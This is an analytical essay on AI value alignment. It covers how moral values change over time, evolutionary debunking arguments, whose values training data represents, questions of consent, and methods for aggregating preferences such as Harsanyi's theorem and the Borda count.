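Most methods learn values once. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes the result as a static snapshot that a deployed model keeps using while its users and the world change. Sotala similarly objects that utility functions don't describe how values develop, and so give no basis for predicting how those values will change. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* and concluded that alignment is best understood as an ongoing process between people and machines.

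ProgressGym, which Qiu and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the most direct attempt to learn from changes in values. They trained 18 language models on text from the thirteenth to the twenty-first century. Researchers can use this sequence to test how well a method keeps up with changing values, predicts the next change from earlier ones, and manages the feedback that arises when people and an AI system influence each other's values. Qiu and colleagues worry that systems trained only on the present will entrench its moral mistakes.

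Extrapolating from how moral views have changed is better than relying on a snapshot of them, and it requires a long record. But a system that does this also needs a way to distinguish progress from other change. Indiana passed the first American compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, and about thirty states eventually had one. Many educated people at the time thought these laws humane and modern. A system trained on the preceding decades and asked in 1927 to predict the next moral advance might well have recommended more compulsory sterilisation.

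We can recognise the abolition of slavery as progress and the spread of sterilisation laws as not, but we do so using our present values, which the same history produced. A better test would look at how a change came about. Abolition gained from the testimony of the people most affected and survived a great deal of argument, while the victims of sterilisation had hardly any say. A system could look for such features in the record. Somebody again has to supply the premise that they are signs of progress, though people with very different values might accept it.

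### Values that evolution may have distorted

Some mistakes might appear in every century, so no study of change could find them. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) examine the argument that evolution has produced mistakes of this kind. In their example, you discover that someone has given you a pill that makes people believe baobab trees are native to Australia. Your belief might still happen to be true, but you would no longer have any reason to hold it. According to debunking arguments, natural selection is like this pill. It shaped our values, and it favours whatever helps organisms to reproduce, with no tendency to favour what is morally true, so our values lack justification.

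If the argument applies to every value, it undermines the whole project, because nobody could guess what to align a system with. Telling the system to follow whatever moral theory is true wouldn't help, since that decision would also rest on a suspect value. Dale and Saad consider such global arguments the least plausible, because rejecting the argument may be more reasonable than giving up so many beliefs. Some philosophers hold that moral truths depend on our attitudes, in which case evolution helped shape those truths as well as our beliefs about them.

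Local versions are more troubling. Philosophers have used them against selfishness, the desire for retribution, and the view that human beings matter far more than other animals. These values are common in the record and across many cultures. Such agreement usually counts in a value's favour, but here a shared evolutionary origin would explain it, so a system shouldn't become more confident in these values merely because it has read more text.

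Dale and Saad don't claim that any of these arguments succeeds, but they think even a disputed argument should affect how confident developers are in different moral views. They also think a capable system might come across the arguments itself and change its values. They favour a parliamentary approach, in which several moral views share influence over what a system does. This prevents one mistaken view from deciding everything, but developers would still have to decide which views to include and how much influence each gets.

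### Whose values

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on value alignment. It reports that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences in their place, and 91% didn't identify any group whose values a system should follow.

The figures probably overstate how narrow the field is. Smart and colleagues chose papers that cite at least one of four well-known works on training systems with human feedback, which made a focus on preferences likely. They also report average agreement between annotators of about 85%, but agreement on the 15 questions in their table averages 70%, and it was 51% on whether a paper treats values as fixed or changing. The finding about unidentified groups is more reliable, with agreement of at least 80%.

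The record doesn't represent humanity by default. More than two billion people still don't use the internet. Most people who have ever lived couldn't write, and those who could were disproportionately rich and male. Infants and animals leave evidence of what they feel but can't state opinions, and future people leave no record at all, although they have the most at stake in what powerful systems do. Collecting more of the same kinds of data mostly adds information about people who are already well represented.

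Many of the people who do appear in the record never agreed to it. In 2003 an American regulator published about half a million emails from some 150 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company, and researchers have used them to train and test language software since. The employees had written to colleagues, friends and spouses. Even people who publish willingly may object to their writing being used to train an AI. A woman who posts about her divorce to comfort strangers, for example, hasn't agreed to help define what an AI treats as normal in a marriage.

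Asking for consent would respect such people, but it would also distort the record. If everyone who objects can withdraw, the remaining data will come from people who care less about privacy, and a system trained on that data will underestimate how much privacy matters. Developers could partly correct for this by counting the refusals, since a refusal also expresses a value.

### Combining people's values

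A system that serves many people has to settle their disagreements somehow. Economists often cite a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose that everyone's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility, that everyone has the same beliefs, and that the system prefers one option to another whenever everybody does. If the system's own preferences also satisfy the axioms, its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

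U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Neither Harsanyi's theorem nor the record determines how much weight each person's utility should get in the sum. Multiplying all of one person's utilities by ten changes none of their choices, but it gives them ten times as much influence over the sum. Harsanyi argued for equal weights, but that means little until someone decides how to put different people's utilities on the same scale. If people have preferential gaps, they don't satisfy the theorem's axioms.

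Developers of language models usually pool many people's ratings without discussing how to weight them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that this amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, in which an option gets a point for each alternative a voter ranks below it. Suppose 100 people rank three policies for a medical assistant that knows a patient is dying.

| Policy | 55 people | 45 people | Borda points |
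|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the patient everything | 1st | 3rd | 110 |
| Tell the patient if asked | 2nd | 1st | 145 |
| Tell the family first | 3rd | 2nd | 45 |

The winning policy is to tell the patient if asked, although 55 of the 100 would rather tell the patient everything. If the developers had left out the policy of telling the family, which is nobody's first choice, telling the patient everything would have won 55 to 45. Whoever chooses the options can therefore change what the system learns, even when everyone answers honestly and keeps the same ranking.

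Counting every rating equally has its own faults. If most raters don't notice a certain kind of insult, the system will learn to treat it as harmless. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people an insult is aimed at, who tend to be better informed about its effects. In other cases they would consider a veto. For instance, most users might enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories, but the writers could reasonably refuse. Both suggestions seem right for these examples, but they require deciding who counts as affected, which is easy for copyright and very hard for abortion.

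Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue against building one system to serve humanity's combined preferences. They doubt that anyone could compute those preferences, and they doubt even more that a company or government able to build such a system would make it impartial. They propose many systems, each following standards for its role that the people concerned have agreed on. A tutor and a legal assistant need different standards, and people who disagree about how to live can still agree on much of what a tutor should do. Ratings from human annotators fit this proposal well, because annotators mostly judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless and rarely say what they want from life.

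Gabriel similarly thinks the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than to discover which beliefs are true. This is probably the most workable approach for systems that many people share, and the record can help by showing where people already agree. But an agreement reflects the bargaining power of those who made it. A company can walk away from talks about its chatbot more easily than its users can, and future people and animals can't take part, so others would have to speak for them.
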